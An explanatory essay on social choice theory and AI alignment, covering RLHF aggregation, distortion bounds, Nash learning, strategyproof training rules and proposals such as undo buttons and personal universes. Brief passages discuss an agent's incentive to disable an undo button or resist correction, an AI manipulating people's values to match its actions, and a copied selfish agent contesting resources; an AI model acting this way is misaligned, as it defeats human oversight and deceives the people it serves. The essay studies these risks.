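Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. It concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, and recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

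The recommendations are sensible, but the argument for them has several problems. Arrow's theorem states that no voting rule meets all of its conditions, but Mishra reads it as showing that there is no unique democratic voting rule. Many rules become available only after someone weakens a condition, which is why developers would have to choose and disclose a rule.

The paper's main example is also a Condorcet cycle, although Mishra doesn't mention this. A 55% majority prefers the first output to the second, 75% prefer the second to the third, and 70% prefer the third to the first. Majority voting therefore has no winner, but Mishra names the second output as the winner. The example meant to illustrate Sen's paradox contains no conflict, because one of the three outputs respects both people's rights and unanimity. A different ranking for the second person would fix the example.

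Sen's theorem shows that a conflict arises for some combinations of preferences, but not that it arises in every population, let alone for every user. It therefore doesn't establish what Mishra infers from it, that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

Conitzer and colleagues use the same theory to find better methods. They propose that several people rank each set of answers, and that developers combine the rankings before training the model, using an openly chosen rule. Current training methods combine the feedback implicitly, typically with a rule close to the Borda count.

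*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies the case where developers have only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues. If each issue has two possible outcomes, developers can choose the available policy that agrees with the most sampled votes. With high probability, this policy's average agreement with the whole population is close to that of the best available policy. A more flexible set of policies requires a larger sample, and halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many votes.

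This method never gives inconsistent answers if all the available policies are consistent, but it doesn't settle every conflict. For example, the three judges' own positions tie, each matching five of the nine votes.

For issues with three or more outcomes, Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem that hold with high probability instead of certainty. One version covers cases where some policies are unavailable. Qiu calls an ordering of two outcomes *privileged* if, for every available policy that reverses the ordering, there is another available policy that follows it and is otherwise the same. The impossibility arises if the privileged orderings for at least one issue form a cycle of three or more outcomes and, in a precise sense, only if they do.

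For example, a jury may refuse to punish someone who stole $5,000 more harshly than someone who stole $50,000. Making the $5,000 thief's sentence more lenient never breaks this rule, but making it harsher might, so the privileged orderings for that defendant needn't form a cycle. Qiu suggests that habits a model acquires before alignment training could restrict its policies in a similar way. But this would avoid the theorem by removing options, and the people who wanted those options would still disagree.

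Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's opinions only shifts the moral choices to deciding who counts, how to represent and weigh their opinions, and which procedure to use. They present this partly as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, but the two papers differ mostly in emphasis, since Conitzer and colleagues also treat these as questions that need deliberate answers. Baum and Slavkovik question even the rule that a method must treat everyone alike, since people might reasonably let whoever has a birthday choose lunch.

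### Can an AI be aligned with everyone?

If "aligned with everyone" means that an AI gives each person their first choice, it is impossible when two people want opposite policies and the AI has to follow one policy for both. This result doesn't require Arrow's theorem. If the phrase means that the AI follows a compromise everyone can accept as fair, Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, because people may accept a rule that violates independence, as the rules of most ordinary elections do.

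Abramowitz and Mattei call a requirement an *Arrovian impossibility* if no single rule satisfies it for every combination of preferences. The requirement leads to an *impasse* if, for some combination, no decision satisfies it. An Arrovian impossibility need not lead to an impasse, so a given population may still have an acceptable policy. Priya and Leo do face an impasse, but only because of their particular preferences. An and Du (2026) similarly warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that worst-case results can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. They add that methods tested only on such data may fail when people vote strategically.

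Schuster and Kilov (2025) raise a more serious objection to a fair compromise, one that doesn't rely on voting theorems. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, they argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles don't give an AI's answer enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about a moral question. A better voting rule might not help, because people can disagree about the rule too.

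Restricting the range of preferences works when people's views fit a pattern, such as a single line from lenient to cautious. On many questions, views won't fit such a pattern, since people may care about privacy, safety and convenience at once.

Lotteries apply more widely. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, which choose an option at random, using probabilities set so that no alternative has a majority advantage over the lottery on average. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the maximal lottery gives each policy a probability of one third. For the 23 voters, it gives A about 27%, B 64% and C 9%. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it, so the nine voters would get Ask. However, Gibbard's theorem implies that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

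Language models choose their words partly at random, and Conitzer and colleagues note that varying the answer to a controversial question may be fairer than always giving the same one. They also suggest combining several representative answers into one response. But when a choice is irreversible, a lottery is fair only before the draw, because the losers can't get a different result later.

Different users can also get different outputs. Ana's assistant could answer directly while Chloe's refers her to a pharmacist. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a phone that blocks nude images because its owner considers them wrong, where a setting based on everyone's opinion would violate the owner's autonomy. (Yampolskiy goes much further and proposes a separate simulated world for each person.)

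Personalisation removes the conflict as long as people care only about their own assistant. If Priya and Leo each decide what to read, Leo gets the novel, although both would rather Priya had it. Personalisation therefore favours individual rights over unanimity when the two conflict. It also fails when the output given to one person affects others, as with instructions for making a weapon. Conitzer and colleagues add that a government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that separate AI systems with different goals may conflict with each other.

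## Aggregation inside training from human feedback

When one model serves many people, its training has to settle their disagreements, whether or not anybody has chosen a voting rule. RLHF does so in three steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. A program fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer y a score r(y), to the annotators' choices.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

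The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer y to answer z with probability

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a response that leads by 1 has a 73% probability. The program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Halpern and colleagues point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot distinguish a conflict between two people from random error.

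### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Suppose the program has unlimited comparisons for one prompt, every pair of answers comes up equally often, and each answer's score can be set independently. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. The predicted share for an answer with score t is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, counting the answer as tied with itself. This average rises with t, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. The Borda count also ranks answers by their share of wins, so the fitted reward ranks them in the same order.

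For example, suppose five annotators rank three answers:

| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B wins the Borda count with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. The fitted scores are about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C. These scores give B a 58% chance of beating A, although B actually wins only 40% of the time. This error arises because B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time, and a single score per answer can't reproduce all three results.

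The third step of training can turn a small lead into near-certainty. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the original model gives the three answers equally often, the best policy with β = 1 gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. With β = 10, it gives B 95% of the time.

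There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, whereas two annotators rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, though critics object that such answers can be bland. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. This changes the voting rule, although it looks like data cleaning. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first.

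The Borda result describes an idealised version of the second step. Real reward models learn from few comparisons per prompt, and a single network has to score every answer to every prompt.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often express the same answer in several ways. Suppose the sample contains four versions of A, so similar that annotators choose between them at random. If each random choice counts as half a point for both versions, each version of A gets 13.5 points and B gets 13. A now wins, although no annotator's preferences have changed, because B faces more opponents that usually beat it.

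Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that standard Bradley-Terry training is not robust to near-duplicates. A robust method must give two nearly identical answers nearly the same reward, and adding a near-duplicate must hardly change the rewards of the other answers.

They repair the method by giving less weight to answers in crowded regions. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. If A, B and C each represent a third of that space, the four versions of A share a weight of one third, and B wins again. The proof requires a space of limited size, a small penalty on large rewards, and preferences that change gradually as answers change. Somebody also has to choose the measure of similarity between answers that the proof requires. A measure based on wording might treat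 "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" as nearly the same.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each answer can have any score, the fitted reward always respects unanimous preferences, such as the five annotators' preference for B over C. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the fitted reward can violate a unanimous preference when it has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, even if every annotator's complete ranking is available for fitting. Their theorem covers many loss functions (formulas that penalise a poor fit), including the Bradley-Terry loss. The function must be either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing, and a tie between two scores must not minimise it.

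Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with small constructions. In a simple case of this kind, two annotators care only about how detailed an answer is, and a third cares only about how cautious it is:

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0015 |
| R | 1 | −2 | 0.51 |
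| S | 3 | −5 | 0.88 |

All three annotators prefer Q to P, but P has the higher score. The best-fitting weights are about −0.82 for detail and −0.67 for caution, so the reward penalises both qualities that people want. A new answer with 1 for both detail and caution would score about −1.5, although every annotator would prefer it to P.

This happens because two of the three annotators prefer S to R, and R to both P and Q. The scores must rise by particular amounts from P to R and from R to S to match how often each answer wins. Only one pair of weights produces those amounts with these features, and both weights are negative. The comparison between P and Q could correct the weights, but these two answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

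A more flexible reward model would solve this case but not every case. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably limited weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Three annotators and two features are enough, but the answers have to be placed very carefully. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction uses 112 answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often large reward models make this mistake.

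Ge and colleagues restore unanimity by replacing the loss with a different voting rule, while Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between the compared answers are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. In the example, annotators would then also compare answers that differ mainly in detail or mainly in caution, which would show that people want both. Even with such data, the fitted reward can contradict a majority whose preferences form a consistent ranking.

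Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity most relevant when the voters are principles, since large groups of people rarely agree completely. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a failure of unanimity means the model earns a higher reward for an answer that is worse on all three.

### Why comparisons don't reveal total welfare

Even a method that uses the comparisons perfectly may not find the answer with the highest total welfare. Suppose each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's utility and η measures how sharply choices depend on differences in utility. With η = 10, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 almost always picks the better one, while someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time.

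Now compare two populations:

| Population | Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 31.6% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| First | 68.4% | 0 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Second | 31.6% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Second | 68.4% | 0.1 | 0 | 73% |

X wins half of all comparisons in both populations. But its average utility is 0.316 in the first and 0.068 in the second, and the reverse is true for Y. If each annotator makes one comparison, even infinitely many annotators can't show which population they come from, so total welfare can't be identified from this data.

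### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss as a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the welfare the method achieves. They consider one prompt at a time, assume that everyone's choices follow the formula above with the same η, and let the number of comparisons grow without limit.

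Suppose there are 100 possible answers, one of which is like X in the first population, while the other 99 are all like Y. Every answer wins half of its comparisons, so no rule can tell which one is X. If X is equally likely to be any of the 100, every rule has a 1% chance of picking it and achieves an average utility of about 0.071. The best possible is 0.316, about 4.5 times as much. With more answers and a majority that cares even less, the ratio approaches

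(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. No rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower distortion than this for every number of answers.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
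| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column is the square of the one before it. Gölz and colleagues also prove that for large η, RLHF's distortion is at least about η, so its worst case lies between about η and the order of η².

More consistent annotators make the problem worse because randomness in people's choices is evidence of how strongly they feel. Someone who picks an answer 73% of the time probably cares less than someone who picks it 99% of the time. If people always pick whichever answer they like better, however slightly, the data contains only the order of their preferences.

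These bounds for RLHF apply when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. Suppose annotators mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, which the original model almost never gives. A tiny minority loves B, while everyone else likes C best and A slightly better than B. B can then beat C slightly more often than A does, and so get a higher reward than A. Because the penalty keeps the trained model away from C, the model gives B instead of A, although A has a much higher average utility.

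This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the original model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, as they might if developers sample the answers from the original model. The question isn't settled. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Oko and colleagues with the subtitle *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

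The results also apply to public leaderboards that fit a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between AI systems, as Chatbot Arena does. The top-ranked system may be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. If the leaderboard doesn't choose the two systems in each comparison independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed η. Gölz and colleagues find this worrying because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked systems more often.

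### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the lower bound by not giving each answer a single score. It treats training as a game between two policies: each gives an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every opponent. In practice, developers approximate such a policy by training it against versions of itself. With one prompt and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery.

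In the cycle from Mishra's paper, 55% of people prefer the first output to the second, 75% prefer the second to the third, and 70% prefer the third to the first. The Borda count picks the second output, so RLHF with a weak penalty would nearly always produce it. A rival policy that always gave the first output would beat the RLHF policy about 55% of the time. Nash learning gives the three outputs with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and no rival wins more than half the time against this mixture. For example, a policy that always gives the first output wins 55% of its contests with the second output and 30% of those with the third. If a tie with the first output counts as half a win, the policy's overall win rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.4 × 55% + 0.1 × 30% = 50%.

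To prove the distortion bound, let W be the average utility of the policy from Nash learning and W* that of the best policy.

1. The policy from Nash learning wins at least half the time against the best policy.
2. The curve σ is steepest at 0 and flattens on both sides, so for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − kv), where k = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.
3. Averaging this over people and answers, with u for the Nash policy's answer and v for the best policy's, gives 0 ≤ W/4 − kW*.
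4. So W*/W is at most 1/(4k), which equals the lower bound given earlier.

The corresponding proof for RLHF uses the inequality twice, which produces the square. The bound for Nash learning also holds with a penalty, if the learned policy is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the original model.

Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it does not always give a better result. With the five annotators from the first example, Nash learning always gives A, because A beats both of the others. If the three annotators who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value A at 0 and B at 1, then A has a total utility of 3 and B has 4.7. RLHF does better in this case. Nash learning also solves only part of the problem with duplicates. Adding exact copies of an answer does not affect a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can, however similar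 they are.

A policy that does well for the whole population may still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to models that receive a user's group memberships as input, perhaps from account settings. Its algorithm achieves the same distortion bound for every group on a fixed list, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per user. Each group's welfare is measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer and the penalty allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

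They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off of six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-off group |
| --- | --- |
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 |
| Serving the coffees at random | 1.12 |
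| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised the population's average welfare but left the worst-off group worse off than it would have been without training. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in this test. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, partly to include unusual preferences, so the gain may be smaller for other groups.

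### Asking each annotator more than once

Several comparisons from the same person can reveal strong preferences that a single comparison from each person would miss. Suppose each annotator compares X and Y twice, choosing afresh each time. If everyone is indifferent, people repeat their first choice 50% of the time. In the first population from the earlier table, they repeat it 73% of the time, which shows that some have strong preferences.

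In two studies, Halpern and colleagues model each annotator's utility as a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per annotator can't show which of two answers is better by an egalitarian standard, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one produce the same data. Under what Halpern and colleagues call mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how many people have each set of preferences. Developers could then maximise any measure of welfare they chose.

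The conditions matter because people in the second population also repeat their first choice 73% of the time. Two rounds are enough to show that strong preferences exist, but not whether they favour X or Y. A third round distinguishes the populations, because X wins all three times for 33% of people in the first population and 27% in the second.

Another study found that asking people to pick the best of three answers also identifies nearly everything about their preferences, again under suitable conditions. Developers could also record how long people take to decide, which carries information about how strongly they feel.

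### Training rules that nobody gains by deceiving

More detailed feedback gives annotators more opportunities to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) looks for *strategyproof* training rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the model chooses between two answers to each query.

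One family of strategyproof rules takes a separate vote on every query. Each vote counts which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. An extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely, and an answer that everyone prefers is always chosen. Exaggerating therefore has no effect, and people can't help their preferred answer by voting for the one they like less. Gibbard's theorem on voting rules that use chance permits fewer strategyproof rules because it allows every possible preference, while this result covers only preferences that are linear in the features.

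Random dictatorship belongs to this family. Developers could implement it with a single model that chooses partly at random, instead of training a separate model for each person and drawing one at random. The single model can give each person the same expected welfare as the draw would, exactly or as closely as the developers like.

RLHF belongs to the family too, but only if annotators always pick the answer they prefer and each query is as common in training as it will be in use. The result also requires a model that chooses each answer with the probability given by the fitted reward. It doesn't cover a model that further training has pushed towards the highest-scoring answers, as in the example with β = 10.

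Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If 99 out of 100 people slightly prefer one answer and the other person would suffer terribly from it, the model still gives that answer 99% of the time. The distortion of random dictatorship therefore has no upper limit, unless only one person's welfare counts.

To protect people like the one in this example, developers can instead maximise total welfare while requiring that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen floor. This gives the same result as maximising a weighted total in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor counts for more. But this method uses the strength of people's preferences, so it doesn't have the same protection against people exaggerating them.

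The researchers compared these rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. In the language-model data, from 2,387 annotators, RLHF, random dictatorship and maximizing total welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, so the extreme case did not arise.

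They calculated these results from preferences fitted to each person's choices. For the language-model answers they used 15 features, and they don't claim that 15 are enough. If the features miss something people care about, someone whose calculated welfare is above the floor may really be below it.

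## Research directions proposed for working within the limits

A floor on everyone's welfare helps only if developers can measure welfare. Brcic and Yampolskiy end their survey with suggestions for coping with goals that nobody can measure or state exactly. They suggest studying how much bad behaviour a plausible explanation can excuse, keeping objectives separate, making decisions reversible, giving each person a simulated world, and defining control and alignment more carefully. Most of these suggestions are a few sentences long and still need much work to become methods.

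### Several objectives and a person who chooses

Brcic and Yampolskiy ask whether adding more measures of success would bring a system closer to what people want. Managers already use scorecards with several measures, and these still create bad incentives. Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest no longer merging the measures into one score.

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A system can discard dominated options and let a person choose among the rest. Suppose a town asks an AI how to rebuild a dangerous junction:

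| Plan | Cost (£ million) | Injuries per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights | 2 | 6 |
| Roundabout | 3 | 4 |
| Underpass | 9 | 1 |
| Four-way stop | 2.5 | 7 |

The system drops the four-way stop because traffic lights dominate it. To choose among the remaining three plans itself, it would need a price for injuries. The lights are best if preventing one injury a year is worth less than £0.5 million, the roundabout if it is worth between £0.5 million and £2 million, and the underpass if it is worth more. If the system gives the councillors all three plans, they can choose one without fixing a price for every future junction.

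This avoids choosing weights in advance, but it doesn't help with goals that nobody listed. If the four-way stop is the only plan that spares a row of shops, the councillors never see it. Adding criteria would help, but it also lengthens the list of undominated plans. With 1,000 plans whose scores are random and unrelated, about 7 on average are undominated on two criteria, 157 on five and 765 on ten. Somebody then has to shorten the list, and if the AI does it, the AI makes much of the choice.

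Brcic and Yampolskiy suspect that people cope by attending to a few criteria at a time and keeping the rest within acceptable bounds. A system could copy this, but choosing the bounds would also involve value judgements. Großmann makes a similar point about recent work that manages conflicting objectives jointly instead of resolving them. He accepts that this work is useful but says it still requires continual choices about values.

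### Undo and consultation

Brcic and Yampolskiy also want people to be able to reverse a choice. They define a catastrophe as a state from which there is no return to the states people want, so an AI would never cause one if people could undo all its effects. Yampolskiy wants an "undo" button even for the decision to put an AI in charge. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view that programmers must at some point set the AI irrevocably in motion.

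Ordinary software has partial versions of an undo button, such as saved copies of files and a delay before an email is sent. But restoring a file doesn't recall a copy that an agent has already sent to a stranger, and a death can't be undone. As in the shutdown problem, an agent also has an incentive to disable the button if reversing its decision would interfere with its goals. Yampolskiy adds that a badly built correction mechanism can become a backdoor for attackers.

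Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 that agents should preserve their ability to carry out future tasks, which discourages irreversible side effects. Großmann accepts that this can work in controlled settings but thinks it is much harder in an open society.

The survey treats continued consultation as necessary for safety, because people's preferences change and a system that stops asking about them may no longer match them. But reviewing 10,000 actions a day at one minute each would take 167 hours, so an agent has to ask mainly about actions that people can't undo. No algorithm can identify these in every case, but the agent could be allowed to act alone only on a list of reversible actions and required to ask about everything else. A short list would mean many needless questions, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

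### A simulated world for each person

If people can't agree on one policy, each could live under a different one. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes that superintelligent AI run a simulated world for each person and keep adjusting it to what that person wants. People might live there as computer emulations, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. The other inhabitants would behave like people but have no experiences. Two people could share a world if they accepted common values, and a "divorce" option would let them separate.

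The proposal assumes that researchers can already learn what each person wants, so it doesn't address unidentifiable rewards. It aims only to avoid combining different people's preferences, and it doesn't fully achieve that.

The simulated worlds would still depend on shared computers and energy in the real one. Somebody would have to decide how much computing power each person gets, how to protect the machines, and whether to create new people. These decisions affect everyone, so the voting theorems apply to them. Yampolskiy lists resource allocation as a problem for further work, along with people who might sabotage other worlds. He argues that if the AI running one world fails, the damage stays inside that world. But if the AI that manages the real world fails, it could harm everyone at once.

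Relationships are also a problem. Suppose Ana wants to live with Ben, but Ben wants to live alone. The AI could give her a simulated Ben, but if she wants Ben himself, the simulation can satisfy her only by deceiving her. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for people to forget that they are in a simulation. But if Ana forgot, she couldn't knowingly ask to leave, and her contentment would no longer show that she had what she wanted.

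Nobody knows whether a simulated Ben could behave like a person for decades without having experiences. If he has experiences, Ana's world contains two people whose wishes may conflict, and Ben exists to please Ana. The danger to simulated people is greater because Yampolskiy would let users play kings or villains.

Yampolskiy claims that his proposal, personal universes, is strictly better for everyone except those who value making other people's worlds suit their occupants less. These may include many ordinary people, such as a parent who doesn't want her son to spend his life as a tyrant in a simulation. In the survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy more cautiously call personal universes a conceptual tool, if not a practical one.

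### Defining the other kinds of control

The order "Disobey!" makes explicit control of any complex agent impossible, so Brcic and Yampolskiy ask for better definitions and for research on the other three kinds of control. One could start by defining an order as a set of acceptable results. For "Please stop the car!", the set contains every result in which the car is stationary. "Disobey!" doesn't specify a set, so under this definition an AI can be under explicit control without obeying it.

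The other kinds of control then differ in how the AI picks a result:

| Kind of control | What the AI picks | What it has to know | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | Any result in the set | What the words mean | The literal result may be dangerous |
| Implicit | A safe result in the set | Which results are safe | Rice's theorem, unless it may refuse orders it can't check |
| Aligned | The result the person meant | The person's intention | Unidentifiable rewards |
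| Delegated | The best result for the person, without an order | The person's well-being | Unidentifiable rewards, and voting theorems if it serves several people |

None of these obstacles makes any kind of control impossible in every case. But the more judgement an AI takes over from a person, the harder it is to obtain the information it needs. The AI becomes less likely to carry out a foolish order literally, but more likely to be mistaken about the person.

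Großmann proposes that aligned control also require people to settle what they intend before they see the outcome. Otherwise they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and nobody can test whether the AI was aligned. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. If an AI had in 2000 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its users might reasonably have considered the AI aligned, whatever the invention led to later.

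One of the survey's proof sketches shows why clearer definitions would help. A selfish agent moves to another computer, but the original stays behind by mistake, and both copies want the same scarce resource. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that neither can perfectly control the other. Yet they grant that one copy may accept the other's control in some circumstances, and they don't define "perfectly".

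### Values that conflict over time or change

Alignment is also hard to define for a single person whose short-term and long-term preferences conflict. Brcic and Yampolskiy give the example of athletes, who suffer now to do well later, and ask how far an AI can temporarily depart from alignment and remain safe.

Suppose Sam loses 6 points of comfort during a 6 a.m. run and gains 10 points of health later, and he gives everything in the future half weight. The evening before, he values the run at (10 − 6)/2 = 2 points, so he asks his assistant to wake him. In the morning he values it at 10/2 − 6 = −1, so he tells the assistant to be quiet. By Worley's definition, the only ranking aligned with Sam at both times is indifference, which gives the assistant no reason to wake him or to stay quiet.

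The assistant could hold Sam to his evening instruction or follow whatever he wants at the moment. It could also count all benefits equally, which favours the run by 4 points. Each rule depends on an assumption about which of Sam's preferences matter, and the assistant can't settle which assumption is right by observing him more closely.

A further problem arises if an AI helps to change the values it is meant to align with, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". An AI judged by the values people end up with can succeed by persuading them to like whatever it does, while one judged by the values they started with fails whenever an honest argument changes someone's mind. A workable definition of alignment would have to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. Großmann prefers a definition by McKinlay and colleagues (2026), which treats alignment as a continuing process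 between people and AI instead of a fixed property. This definition fits changing values better, but it doesn't make that distinction.

Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest that humanity might take control of how its values change. AI might lead the process, guided by "meta-principles", and education could teach a more consistent ethics. This would make alignment easier by changing people to suit it. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* includes the opposite argument, that overcoming inconsistent values this way would turn humanity into something it is not. The meta-principles would also have to come from somewhere, and people disagree about them too.

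### Finding impossibility theorems by computer

Brcic and Yampolskiy would like researchers to treat requirements as constraints and explore which combinations are possible. Researchers already do this for voting rules.

Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, began by showing that a rule satisfying Arrow's conditions for a large group could be turned into one for a smaller group, for example by making two voters always agree. They therefore only had to rule out such a rule for two voters and three options. Two voters can submit 36 combinations of rankings, and a rule gives one of 6 results for each, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. Their program avoided checking them all by building rules piece by piece and abandoning each one as soon as it violated unanimity or independence. In less than a second, it found the only two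 rules that satisfy these conditions, both of which are dictatorships.

Tang and Lin's program also listed the rules for this small case that satisfy independence, without requiring Arrow's other conditions. There were few enough to inspect one by one, and doing so led to a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

Other researchers use *SAT solvers*, programs that determine whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, demonstrate the method for three voters and three options. They look for a rule that elects any option most voters rank first, and under which nobody gains by misreporting. This translates into 12,048 conditions on 648 true-or-false statements about who wins each possible election. A solver shows in less than a second that no such rule exists. Another program then extracts nine conditions that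 already conflict, involving only five elections:

| Election | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority's first choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B | None |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C | A |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | None |
| 4 | A, B, C | C, A, B | C, A, B | C |
| 5 | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | B |

In election 3, if A won, voter 2 could misreport her ranking as in election 4 and get C, which she prefers. If C won, voter 1 could misreport as in election 5 and get B. So B must win election 3. In election 1, if B won, voter 3 could misreport as in election 2 and get A. If A or C won, voter 2 could misreport as in election 3 and get B, her favourite. Election 1 therefore has no possible winner.

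Geist and Endriss (2014, first published in 2011) also automated the choice of requirements in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*. They studied how someone who can rank single outcomes should rank sets of outcomes without knowing which outcome in a set will happen. One principle is that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Another is that if one set is better than a second, adding the same new outcome to both doesn't reverse their order. Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that these principles conflict when there are at least six outcomes.

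Geist and Endriss proved that for principles with a certain logical form, any conflict in a small case persists in every larger one. They then searched about a million combinations drawn from 20 principles, with up to eight outcomes, and found 84 impossibility theorems. They counted a combination only if dropping any one principle removed the conflict. One theorem shows that four principles conflict, although a paper from 2000 had claimed they were compatible.

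Later researchers applied solvers to voting rules that use chance and to the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. When the requirements are compatible, the solver produces a rule that meets them in the case tested, so the method can also help design voting rules.

The solver-based method works best for theorems about preferences. Researchers have to state every requirement exactly and then reduce the question to a small finite case. Nobody has yet stated "harms no one" exactly. For questions about what programs do, no general reduction to small finite cases can exist, because a solver could then decide the halting problem.

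### Three views of what the theorems are for

Yampolskiy treats the theorems as evidence against building superintelligence. He concludes that no controllable design exists and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. But he recommends milder steps, such as considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and increasing funding for safety research, which can make AI safer but not perfectly safe. He also suggests combining many narrow AI systems, which are easier to control individually, instead of building one general system.

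The case for a moratorium doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem, because it may be reason enough to wait that nobody has shown a dangerous product is safe. A theorem covering every feasible design would still strengthen the case. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that proving alignment impossible would help everyone coordinate, since nobody wants to build an unaligned AI. Existing theorems don't cover every feasible design, so they can't yet do this.

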